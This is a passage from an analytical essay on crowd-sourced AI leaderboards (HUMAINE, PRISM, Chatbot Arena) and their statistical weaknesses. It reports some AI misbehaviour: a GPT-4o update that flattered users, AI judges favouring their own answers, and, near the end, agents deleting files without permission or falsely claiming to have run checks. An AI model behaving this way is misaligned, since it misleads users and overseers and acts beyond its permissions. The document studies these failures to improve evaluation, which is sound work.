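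An algorithm based on TrueSkill, a rating method for games, chose the pairs whose results were hardest to predict. As on Chatbot Arena, this spread the comparisons unevenly. Each of the 378 possible pairs had about 63 comparisons on average, but only about six within a single stratum, which is too few to tell a cycle within that stratum from noise.

The researchers may have counted submissions rather than people when they reported 23,404 participants. People could take part repeatedly, yet the 119,890 answers, at five per comparison, make 23,978 comparisons, barely more than one per participant. An earlier abstract by Petrova and colleagues reports 21,352 participants, while Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), the post that launched the leaderboard, gives the same number for completed sets of answers. The researchers' statistical model has no term for the individual judge, so if some people answered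 several times, the published margins of error are too narrow.

All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants and lists Google among its customers. Google's system came first in the survey. Participants could not see the systems' names, and there is no evidence that Prolific's relationship with Google affected the result. But Prolific benefits commercially if AI developers conclude that they need carefully recruited samples. The votes are public, so outsiders can analyse them. *The State of HUMAINE*, Prolific's update with data up to June 2026, says the company withholds the conversations so that developers cannot tune their systems to them.

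### One message for two conversations

Because every message went to both systems, some messages fitted only one of the two conversations, and this problem grows as the conversations go on. If one system asks a question and the other makes a suggestion, a judge can either respond to both, which sends each system a sentence about something it never mentioned, or respond to only one and leave the other unanswered.

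This is a particular problem for the question about fluidity and adaptiveness, which asks how well each system responded to the user. The ratings may partly reflect how well a system copes with messages meant for the other system. This could most disadvantage systems that ask questions. Judges might also learn to write only messages that make sense as replies to both systems, which would turn the conversation into a series of separate requests.

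The problem is probably smaller for factual questions than for personal advice. An AI system classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and 10.5% as personal advice. A direct test would randomly assign some judges to have two separate conversations, as in Google's tutoring studies, and check whether the ranking changed.

One advantage of the format over those studies' transcripts is that judges watch both replies arrive, so they can take speed into account when choosing. Some participants complained about slow systems but chose them anyway because the answers had more substance.

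### Thirty ratings and four factors

Petrova and colleagues chose the four attribute questions after a pilot with 514 people, recruited to match the US population. Each person used a different AI system for each of six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals or following up on a job application. They then gave 30 ratings of each experience, covering qualities such as accuracy, tone, flexibility and honesty.

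The researchers used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying qualities, called factors, that could explain why ratings rise and fall together. If people who rate a system as effective also tend to rate it as useful and comprehensive, one factor may explain all three ratings. Versions with three and five factors gave impossible results, in which the factors explained more than 100% of the variation in some ratings. A version with four factors was more stable.

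Petrova and colleagues also tested a theory with five factors: task effectiveness, communication, reasoning, adaptiveness and trust. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the estimate means that the two could not be distinguished from the ratings. They combined the two into one question about task performance and reasoning. They found that adaptiveness was also closely tied to both, but kept it in a separate question with fluidity, as a compromise between the data and the distinctions they wanted to make.

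They report that the ratings within each of the four final groups were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.893 and 0.969. For groups of six or eight ratings, this implies average correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. But a high alpha shows only that the ratings within a group agree. If one general impression had produced all the ratings, any way of grouping them would have given high alphas.

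The pilot may also exaggerate the overlap, because people rated one system at a time. Generous people rate every quality higher and harsh people rate every quality lower, so the ratings correlate even if each person distinguishes between the qualities. Comparisons avoid this problem. The pilot is a good reason to doubt that people separate 30 qualities, but it doesn't show whether they separate four when they compare systems.

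### Whether the four answers differ

In the main survey, some systems' ranks changed considerably from one question to another. Mistral's Magistral Medium was second on fluidity, seventh on task performance and 12th on trust. xAI's Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on both communication and fluidity. If judges had answered every question from one general impression, only chance could have produced these differences.

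A later result makes chance a less likely explanation. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports 199 direct comparisons between Terra and Sol, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Excluding ties, judges preferred Terra 74% of the time on task performance but 61% on communication. Some of this gap could arise because judges declare more ties on task performance, which may leave only the clearer differences. However, Terra also ranked 14th of 54 systems on task performance and 29th on communication, and each ranking compares systems on the same question.

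The answers still overlap heavily. In the larger dataset that Prolific analysed in 2026, a single factor explained 65% of the variation in the five answers, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.6 between them. Prolific calls this a halo effect, but the figure doesn't establish one, because a system can really be better in several ways at once. One of the five questions also asks for an overall judgment, which ought to correlate with the other four.

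Prolific also sorted 48,864 votes that had an overall winner by how the attribute answers related to the overall choice.

| Pattern | Share of votes | Would use the winner again (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Every attribute favours the winner, with at most one tie | about 42% | 4.52 |
| Some attributes favour the winner and the rest tie | about 41% | 4.40 |
| At least one attribute favours the loser | about 17% | 4.27 |

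In about one vote in six, a judge preferred one system but thought the other was better at something. Careless clicking could explain some of these votes, but judges with mixed answers were also slightly less keen to use the winner again, as we would expect if they had noticed real drawbacks. People seem to separate the four attributes to some extent, though much less than four separate rankings suggest.

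### Why most trust answers were ties

Judges declared a tie on 65% of the questions about trust, ethics and safety, but on only 10% of the questions about the overall winner. The tie rate for communication was 17% to 20%, depending on age. For task performance, it was 32% among people aged 18 to 34 and 39% among those aged 55 and over.

Prolific's launch post mentions two possible explanations for the ties on trust. The leading systems may have become similarly safe, or the question may not have applied to many of the topics that judges chose. Trustworthiness may also be hard to judge from a short chat. Finally, the question combined reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety, so some judges may have chosen a tie because each system was better on a different quality.

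Prolific's later analysis gives some support to the view that the topic matters, since votes in which judges trusted the loser more were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. But the survey would need a "not applicable" option to separate judges who saw no difference from those who had nothing to judge. Petrova and colleagues recommend scenarios designed to raise questions of trust. Prolific's *Leaderboards* now includes a health scenario, for which practising clinicians check the advice that members of the public have judged.

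The number of ties also changes how a gap between two systems appears in the results. HUMAINE uses Davidson's formula with a separate tie parameter, ν, for each question. Two equal systems tie about 10% of the time when ν = 0.22 and 65% of the time when ν = 3.71. The table shows the results when one system leads by η = 0.5, equivalent to 174 Elo points.

| Tie parameter | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins plus half the ties |
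|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 0.22 | 66.6% | 8.9% | 24.5% | 71% |
| ν = 3.71 | 27.6% | 62.2% | 10.2% | 59% |

The better system wins 73% of the decided comparisons in both rows, but its lead looks much smaller in the second. The second row also contains less information about which system is better, because 65% of the comparisons on trust are ties. Of the roughly 1,700 comparisons each system took part in, only about 600 have a winner on trust, compared with about 1,500 on the overall question.

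Ranks on trust are therefore less certain than the others. When Prolific launched the leaderboard with 27 systems, Grok 3 had a small lead on trust. In the published paper, which includes one more system and about 2,600 more comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on trust. Magistral's 12th place on trust is also less certain than its second place on fluidity.

### Demographic terms and census weights

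The statistical model gives each system a baseline score for each question, then adjusts it for the judge's age, ethnicity and politics. For systems A and B, A's advantage is

η = (θA − θB) + (uA − uB)/√3,

where θ is the baseline score and u is the sum of a system's three adjustments for that judge. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of the three characteristics about as large as the effect of one would be.

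Suppose Heron's baseline is 0.1 above Lark's. Compared with Lark, Heron gains 0.3 with younger judges and loses 0.3 with older ones, and judges' ethnicity and politics make no difference. Heron's advantage is then 0.27 among younger judges and −0.07 among older ones. With ν = 0.22, Heron wins 57% and loses 33% of its comparisons with Lark among younger judges, but wins 42% and loses 48% among older ones.

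The size of the adjustments depends on how consistent the pattern is. If age groups differ clearly across many systems, the model allows large adjustments for age. If the differences look like noise, it shrinks the adjustments towards zero. This makes extreme results for small groups less likely, but it can also hide a real difference that affects only a few systems.

Because Prolific recruited similar numbers from each group, the sample did not match the population. Post-stratification corrects for this by weighting each group's results by its share of the population in the census. Suppose Heron wins 60% of comparisons with Lark among the youngest third of a sample, 50% among the middle third and 40% among the oldest. Its average win rate in the sample is 50%. If those groups make up 25%, 35% and 40% of the population, its weighted win rate is 48.5%, and Lark ranks higher.

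Petrova and colleagues apply the same idea to the adjustments in the model. The weights can correct only for the characteristics they include, and they leave out gender, education and income. People who sign up for paid online studies may also differ from others of the same age, ethnicity and politics. For instance, a 60-year-old on Prolific is probably more comfortable with computers than most people of that age.

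### The ranking in 2025 and 2026

The researchers used the adjusted scores to calculate how many points each system would earn on average if it were compared once with each of the other 27, and ranked the systems by that total. A win counted as one point and a tie as half a point. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best. DeepSeek's V3 came second, and many of the systems below it were too close to separate.

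That order is now out of date. In Prolific's ranking of 51 systems in June 2026, three newer Gemini systems took the first three places, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same four systems led in July, when the leaderboard had 54 systems. The three versions of GPT-5.6 entered at 27th (Terra), 36th (Luna) and 38th (Sol), behind OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 Chat at 11th.

Bhatia warns that the roughly 1,100 comparisons for each new system are enough to place it in a tier but not to determine its exact rank. Fable 5, in fourth place, beat 27th-placed Terra in only about six of ten comparisons, so a difference of ten percentage points covers 23 places. With 1,100 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.5 points, equivalent to three to four places in that part of the table.

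Bhatia suggests that OpenAI's more technical systems rank low because few participants ask technical questions. Fewer than 3% of conversations were about technical assistance, and judges declared ties on roughly four in ten questions about task performance. When both systems can do the task, conversational style is more likely to decide the vote. A company choosing a coding assistant would therefore learn little from the ranking.

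### How much of a rank shift is real

Petrova and colleagues measured how far a system's rank in each demographic group was from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older judges in both countries.

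Sampling error alone would shift the rankings somewhat. Participants in each stratum made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so each system appeared in roughly 130 to 190 of them, and its win rate had a standard error of about four percentage points. If the systems' true win rates were evenly spaced from 30% to 70%, about 1.5 points apart, and every group had the same preferences, chance would still move the average system roughly two places. If chance and real differences are independent, the squares of the shifts they cause add up, so an observed shift of 2.8 places would imply a real shift of about two.

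This is only a rough guide. The model's shrinkage removes some of the noise, which may be why the shifts for ethnicity and politics are below two places. But it shrinks differences less for age, where the estimated pattern is stronger, so more noise may remain there. A better check would be to shuffle the age labels among participants at random, refit the model, and repeat this many times. This would show how large a shift chance produces with the same systems and sample sizes.

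The effect of age is probably real, because it is about twice as large as the effects of politics and ethnicity and moved Magistral and Gemini in the same direction in both countries. The difference between politics and ethnicity is much less convincing, because the launch post described disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low, the opposite order from the later paper.

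The model also assumes that demographic effects add up, so that a preference among young people is equally strong whatever their politics. If a system appealed to young Conservatives but not to young Labour voters, the model would miss it. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption by examining how often different combinations of groups declared ties. For age and politics, interactions (differences that the separate effects could not explain) accounted for 7% of the variation in the US and 35% in the UK. The highest figure was 50%, for politics and ethnicity in the UK.

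Much of this could be noise. The largest US interaction was two percentage points, while the tie rate for the smallest US combination, with 170 people, has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The largest UK interaction was 8.5 points, but one UK combination had only 26 comparisons, giving a standard error of about six points. More importantly, tie rates do not show which systems people preferred. Young Conservatives and young Labour voters could declare ties equally often and still favour opposite systems. Petrova and colleagues kept the additive model partly because combinations of all three characteristics had a median of only 105 comparisons.

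### Small differences between groups, larger ones between people

Prolific's 2026 update found that demographics explain only about 1% of the variation in how much people wrote in optional comments. It concludes from this that demographics barely affect how people judge, which appears to contradict the paper, but the figure does not measure which system people choose. A separate measure showed that demographic groups also barely differed in how their attribute answers related to their overall choice.

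A characteristic that explains almost nothing about individual choices can still change a ranking. Suppose younger judges choose a system 52% of the time and older judges 48%, and the two groups are the same size. Age then explains less than 0.2% of the variation in individual choices, but between Fable 5 and Terra in the 2026 table, a difference of four percentage points corresponds to about nine places. A large shift in rank can therefore be real but matter little to most users.

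Personal habits seem to matter more for how people answer. Judges who gave a particular pattern of attribute answers once were, on average, 2.7 times as likely to give it again as chance would predict. A person's earlier answers also helped predict whether they would declare a tie. HUMAINE's model uses one tie parameter per question for everyone, so it can't account for some judges nearly always picking a winner while others often declare ties.

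Prolific also reports that a system's win share varied by 25 to 40 percentage points between different patterns of answers, far more than between demographic groups. This comparison is less informative than it seems because Prolific defines the patterns from the same answers that record the vote, so they can't be used to predict who will prefer which system.

Prolific could correctly predict people's choices from their conversations only about 66% of the time, and adding information about the judge made little difference. The company suggests that this limit matches the 65% of variation in the answers that one factor explained. There is no clear reason why the two figures should match, since random guesses would be right 50% of the time but explain none of the variation. The unpredictable choices could reflect stable tastes that Prolific did not measure, or judges who would answer differently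 on another day. Showing the same people the same comparisons twice would help distinguish these explanations, but Prolific has not yet done so.

Some features of the replies did help predict the winner. With the two systems' general strength held fixed, a reply that an AI judge scored one standard deviation higher for achieving the user's goal had 1.28 times the odds of winning. The figure was 1.12 for flattery and 0.96 for length. In an otherwise even contest, these odds correspond to win rates of about 56%, 53% and 49%. The small advantage for flattery fits Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but here nobody varied flattery while keeping the rest of the reply the same. The AI judge's scores may also contain errors.

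### PRISM's wider sample

PRISM, a 2024 dataset, covers far more countries than HUMAINE but has fewer participants. Its participants gave ratings instead of saying which of two systems was better.

| | HUMAINE, published study | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23,404 reported | 1,500 |
| Countries | 2 | 75 |
| Systems | 28 | 21 |
| Conversations or comparisons | about 24,000 comparisons | 8,011 conversations |
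| Topics | Free choice | Mainly values and controversial issues |
| Answers | A, B or tie on five questions | Ratings linked to detailed personal profiles |

PRISM's participants come from 75 countries, with an average of only 20 people per country. Most countries have fewer than that, because PRISM includes separate samples designed to match the populations of the US and the UK. PRISM's range of countries means it can include views that HUMAINE misses, but it can't produce a reliable ranking for each country.

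The survey's advantage is that it collects more information about each person. Participants held more than five conversations on average, and researchers can connect their ratings with their backgrounds and stated preferences. They can check whether a person consistently values the same qualities, which a single comparison would not reveal. Several ratings from the same person also help researchers correct for how generously that person rates.

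According to a Hugging Face dataset card, PRISM participants used seven sliders to rate the quality of the reply they had selected. These attribute ratings can help explain what participants thought of that reply. Unlike HUMAINE's questions, they can't show whether it was better on each attribute, because there are no matching ratings for the rejected replies.

The topics also make it hard to compare how much people disagreed in the two studies. PRISM sought topics on which it expected people and cultures to differ, while most HUMAINE participants asked for information. People from different countries might agree on which system explains a recipe better but disagree on which handles a question about religion better. If HUMAINE had used PRISM's topics, its demographic differences might have been larger, and its judges might have found more reasons to distinguish between systems on trust.

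## Open public voting

Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors type whatever they like and vote on the answers from two unnamed systems. If they can't decide, they can keep chatting with both. The site shows the names only after the vote. It doesn't recruit or pay its voters, but they get free use of leading AI systems.

When Chiang and colleagues described the site in 2024, it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The company also ranks systems that make images and videos, so not all of the votes are about chatbots.

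Arena sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how systems perform with its users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Arena (2026) announced in October that investors had valued the company at $3.1 billion. Arena now earns part of its income from the developers it ranks, though there is no evidence that paying customers rank higher.

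### Who votes, and on what

The site's main strength is that visitors ask their own questions. Chiang and colleagues sorted these into about 600 topics, from poetry to databases, and the largest made up only 1% of the total. The mix of topics affects how far apart systems appear. In a small test with an AI judge, GPT-4 beat Meta's Llama 2 on 97% of requests to program a game in Python but only 53% of requests for film recommendations. If visitors asked more about films, the leaderboard would show a smaller gap between the two.

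The questions come from real users, but they do not represent everything people ask AI systems. Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, note that one release of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Visitors also repeat themselves and one another. Of the questions sent to Singh and colleagues' own systems in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

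Unlike HUMAINE, Arena does not recruit people by age, ethnicity or politics, so its ranking can't be weighted to match a population. Since November 2025, it has published separate rankings for questions related to different occupations, such as law and medicine. These categories describe the question rather than the person asking it, since a legal question may come from a lawyer or from someone who can't afford to hire one.

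Each vote also records a visitor's overall judgment without the reason for it. The visitor may have chosen an answer because it was correct, because it arrived first or because it was funny. More votes would measure these visitors' preferences more precisely, but would not show what other people prefer or why anyone voted as they did.

### How good the votes are

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, judge 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and another set between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students, who did not know which system had written which answer, checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison. They agreed with the visitors' votes 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to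 visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo was much better than both rivals. Two people who each choose it 80% of the time will agree on 68% of comparisons even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. The table compares actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance from the published win rates, assuming no ties.

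| GPT-4 Turbo's rival | Who is compared | Actual agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% |

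On average, visitors agreed with the experts only about six percentage points more often than expected by chance. The check therefore shows that visitors and experts favour the same system when one is clearly better, but it provides little evidence about individual votes or close contests. Visitors also gave GPT-4 Turbo a smaller lead (76% to 81%) than the experts did (83% to 89%), as we would expect if some visitors voted carelessly.

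Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, checked 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Two people choosing at random would disagree 50% of the time. The result would be strong evidence that the votes are unreliable if the sample were random, but weaker evidence if it consisted of close contests, where even experts often disagree. Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid votes are poor.

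Some visitors vote without trying to judge. Chiang and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of systems. They tested this method on 25 people who had typed nonsense or repeatedly sent "hi", and on 25 ordinary visitors. A strict setting caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one ordinary visitor, while a looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

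### Adjusting for length and formatting

People who read answers side by side often favour the longer one, and headings, lists and bold type may also attract votes. In August 2024 the site's researchers introduced an adjustment called style control, which adds these differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sA − sB + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄)).

Here x₁ measures the difference in length, and x₂, x₃ and x₄ measure the differences in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the researchers take (LA − LB)/(LA + LB), where LA and LB are the lengths of the two answers, and divide it by its standard deviation across all votes. They treat the other three differences in the same way. They then estimate the four β values together with the systems' scores. They can separate the β values from the scores because answers from the same pair of systems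 vary in length from one question to the next. If Heron beats Lark more often when its answer is longer, β₁ rises.

In the first version, β₁ was about 0.25 and the other three values were between 0.02 and 0.03, so length mattered far more than formatting. Suppose Heron writes 600 words and Lark writes 400, and the standard deviation of the ratio is 0.25. The ratio is 0.2, so x₁ is 0.8 and length adds 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 to Heron's advantage, or about 35 Elo points. If Heron wins 55% of the votes, its whole lead is about 0.2, so the two systems have about equal scores after the adjustment.

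The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. The smaller systems GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading systems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the version of ChatGPT that had been leading.

The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. Heron's answer may be longer because it includes a worked example that readers find useful, or because it answers both parts of a question when Lark answers only one. The formula attributes the extra votes to length in both cases. It estimates which model would win if the two answers were equally long and similarly formatted, but people who use Heron get its longer answers.

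The adjustment also uses one value of β₁ for every kind of question, although people may want a detailed explanation but a short answer to a simple factual question. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects on answers that used web search, and went back to the unadjusted formula for its web search leaderboard. Arena acknowledged in 2026 that there is nothing wrong with rewarding good style. The greater worry is that style hides errors, which the adjustment doesn't measure.

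### Removing two votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two systems. They then removed the votes that contributed most and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm that the order had changed.

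| Data | Comparisons | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 set questions, expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two systems were preview versions of GPT-4. Both removed votes were losses by the second-ranked system, to systems ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley–Terry fit, more unexpected votes have more influence. If a system had a predicted 90% chance of winning a comparison, losing it pulls the system's score down almost twice as hard as losing an even contest.

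The result shows that the two versions were practically tied, not that the whole ranking depends on two votes. Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The percentage of votes that must be removed can also mislead, because it makes larger sets of votes seem more fragile even when the order is equally certain. If A beats B in 5,050 of 10,000 votes, its lead is one standard error, and removing 101 of its wins (1% of the votes) reverses the order. If A beats B in 500,500 of a million votes, its lead is also one standard error, but removing 1,001 wins (0.1%) is enough.

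Arena handles near-ties by letting systems with overlapping intervals share a rank. This is a good answer to most of the criticism, since a reader who sees two systems tied for first will not care which has a slightly higher score. But Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on intervals, and found cases in which a system was no longer the sole leader after they removed a small share of votes.

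They suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also compared only six systems, so the gaps between adjacently ranked systems may have been larger. Removing 17 basketball games was enough to change the top-ranked team, even though careless voting can't affect game results.

Deliberate manipulation is a more serious risk than a few odd votes. Huang and colleagues cite an attack by Min and colleagues that substantially changed the top ranks by adding a few hundred votes to 1.7 million. Attackers can do this because they can often tell which system wrote an answer even when the site hides the system's name.

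### Testing many versions in private

Developers can test unreleased systems on Arena under made-up names. Singh and colleagues collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and seven from Amazon. They worked out who had made each system partly by asking it, so some attributions may be wrong. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer whose systems are on the leaderboard.

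A developer that tests several versions and releases the one with the highest score benefits from luck. Suppose all the versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 Elo points. On average, the highest score will be 5.6 points above the true level with two versions, 15.4 with ten, and about 20 with 27. On a leaderboard where 63 points separate first place from tenth, as in LMArena's 2025 example, an extra 20 points could raise a model several places.

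If the versions also differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 20²), or 22.4, and the highest score tends to be further above the average. On average, 20²/(10² + 20²), or 80%, of that version's lead over the average version reflects higher quality.

| Versions tested | Gain if all are equally good | Gain if they differ | Part of that gain that is real |
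|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 13 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 34 points | 28 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 45 points | 36 points |

Singh and colleagues ran a similar simulation, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The first result would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

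They also tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of one Cohere system scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other systems between them. The 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, so chance can easily explain it. A developer could have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Cohere system scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine systems between them.

The site replied that it publishes a score only for the version a developer releases. This stops a developer from advertising one version's score and releasing another, but, as the programmer Simon Willison objected, the developer can still choose the version with the best score without disclosing the others. According to The Decoder, the site also disputed that testing more versions automatically gives an advantage, and said it tried to meet every developer's request for testing.

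LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. This is true of the part that comes from luck. If a system starts with 2,000 votes from private testing, another 2,000 will roughly halve that error, and using only the new votes would remove it at once. New votes do not remove the real gain in the last column, because the released version does please Arena's visitors more than the average version would have. That gain is still an advantage over developers who could not test as many versions on the same visitors.

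LMArena promised to state openly that all developers may test several versions. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for any system that it had tested anonymously before release. Singh and colleagues had gone further, asking LMArena to limit the number of private versions, such as to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently.

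### Unequal access to votes and questions

Developers also learn from the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's systems had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 systems with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Part of the difference came from how often the site showed each system. An OpenAI or Google system appeared in as many as 34% of comparisons in a day, while no system from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI exceeded about 3%. The site had also stopped showing 205 of 243 public systems, although it listed only 47 as retired.

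To estimate how useful the arena's data is for training, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small system that differed only in the share of training data that came from the arena. They tested each version on difficult questions from Arena, where GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, and on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU |
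|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, where a system learns to do well on one test without improving in general. But MMLU uses multiple-choice questions, which don't show whether a system has become better at conversation, so Arena data might be good training for a chatbot. The experiment does show that a developer with more of the site's data could gain an advantage on its leaderboard. The size of the gain is uncertain because an AI judge decided the results and the researchers trained each version only once.

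In its reply, the site noted that it had published its code and millions of user interactions. It said it was considering a fairer way to choose which systems to show, and promised to explain how it retires systems and to mark the retired ones. Public releases help smaller developers, but they arrive later than the data that large developers collect directly from the site's traffic. The delay matters because Singh and colleagues found that recent questions best predict the next month's.

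### The Llama 4 version that Meta did not release

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because they found it worse than lower-ranked systems, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the one people could download. Surge AI describes how this version answered a simple question about the time with bullet points, bold type and emojis.

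The site responded that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and said Meta should have made clearer that this was a customised version. The site released more than 2,000 of its comparisons for public review and changed its rules. It also added the downloadable version, which TechCrunch reported a few days later was in 32nd place.

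The votes for the experimental version may have been sincere, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about a different system with the same name. The case gives a rough idea of how much tuning for the site's voters can raise a system's score, although the two versions may have differed in other ways. A developer could avoid the controversy by releasing the tuned version, and the leaderboard would then be accurate even if people disliked the system in longer use.

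### The GPT-4o update

The same month, OpenAI found that users' approval could be a poor guide. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default system in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's own tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results.

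This evidence came from a trial and from ratings of single replies, not from pairs of conversations. In the trial, which took place before the release, OpenAI gave the old and new versions to different groups of users and compared how the groups responded. The ratings came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had used as a training signal. OpenAI later concluded that this signal had weakened another that had been limiting flattery.

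The case therefore does not show that side-by-side voting would have led to the same mistake. A visitor who saw a flattering answer beside a plain one might have noticed the flattery more easily. But both methods record what people like at the time, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that people rate advice more highly when it takes their side.

### New methods in 2026

Arena made three large changes in 2026. First, in March, it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single system into comparisons between two randomly chosen systems, and in May it began counting these votes. These voters were already in the middle of a conversation, often about code or other difficult work, so the rankings now also include votes from people who did not come to compare systems.

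The new votes also had new biases towards the answer on the left and towards systems from the same developer as the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, as it does for style. The developer term raises a similar difficulty, because users of a system's predecessor may favour the new system for the good reason that they like how that developer's systems write. People can also skip these votes but can't declare a tie, which tends to widen the gaps between systems.

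In July, Arena added a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. AI search agents check the factual claims in a sample of answers, and the answer whose claims have the higher average chance of being true wins a separate "factuality" comparison. Arena then fits one set of scores to both kinds of result, with 75% of the weight on votes and 25% on fact-checks. If only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer ties when its claims are true on the whole and loses when they are false, so a system is not penalised for making no checkable claims.

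The agents checked more than two million claims and judged 87% of those on the text leaderboard to be true. Answers contained about five claims each, which implies roughly two false claims in every three answers. Systems that people preferred were only slightly more factual. When Arena gave more weight to facts, OpenAI's and xAI's systems generally rose or stayed in place, Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed in place, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. If the AI checkers are reliable, this is strong evidence that votes fail to reflect much of the difference in accuracy between systems. The factuality ranking is optional, and the default text leaderboard still uses only votes.

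Arena also started publishing estimated scores for new systems before enough people have voted. It has reason to be careful about using AI judges for this, because it found in September that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

The largest departure from pairwise voting is Agent Arena, which opened in June and ranks systems on tasks such as writing software or analysing files. These tasks can involve hundreds of steps, which would be hard to compare side by side. Arena randomly assigns a system to each session and measures what happens. The original ranking used five signals:

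- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's comments contained more praise than complaints
- whether the system fixed its mistakes when the user corrected it
- how quickly it recovered from errors in typed computer commands
- whether it tried to use tools that did not exist

For each signal, Arena calculates how much better or worse a system does than the average system, then averages the five results. Random assignment makes the comparison fair even though nobody sees two systems at once. But averaging gives every signal the same weight, and users might care much more about whether the task succeeded than about a failed command that the system quickly fixed.

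Measured signals can also reward the wrong behaviour. Arena's measure of corrections originally gave credit for fixing mistakes but not for avoiding them, so a system that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Its measure of recovery from command errors excluded sessions without errors. Arena changed both measures in the autumn, and many systems' positions on the command measure shifted. In October it added an index of failures such as deleting files without permission or falsely claiming to have run checks. A user who sees only the finished work, or a voter comparing two finished answers, could easily miss these failures.
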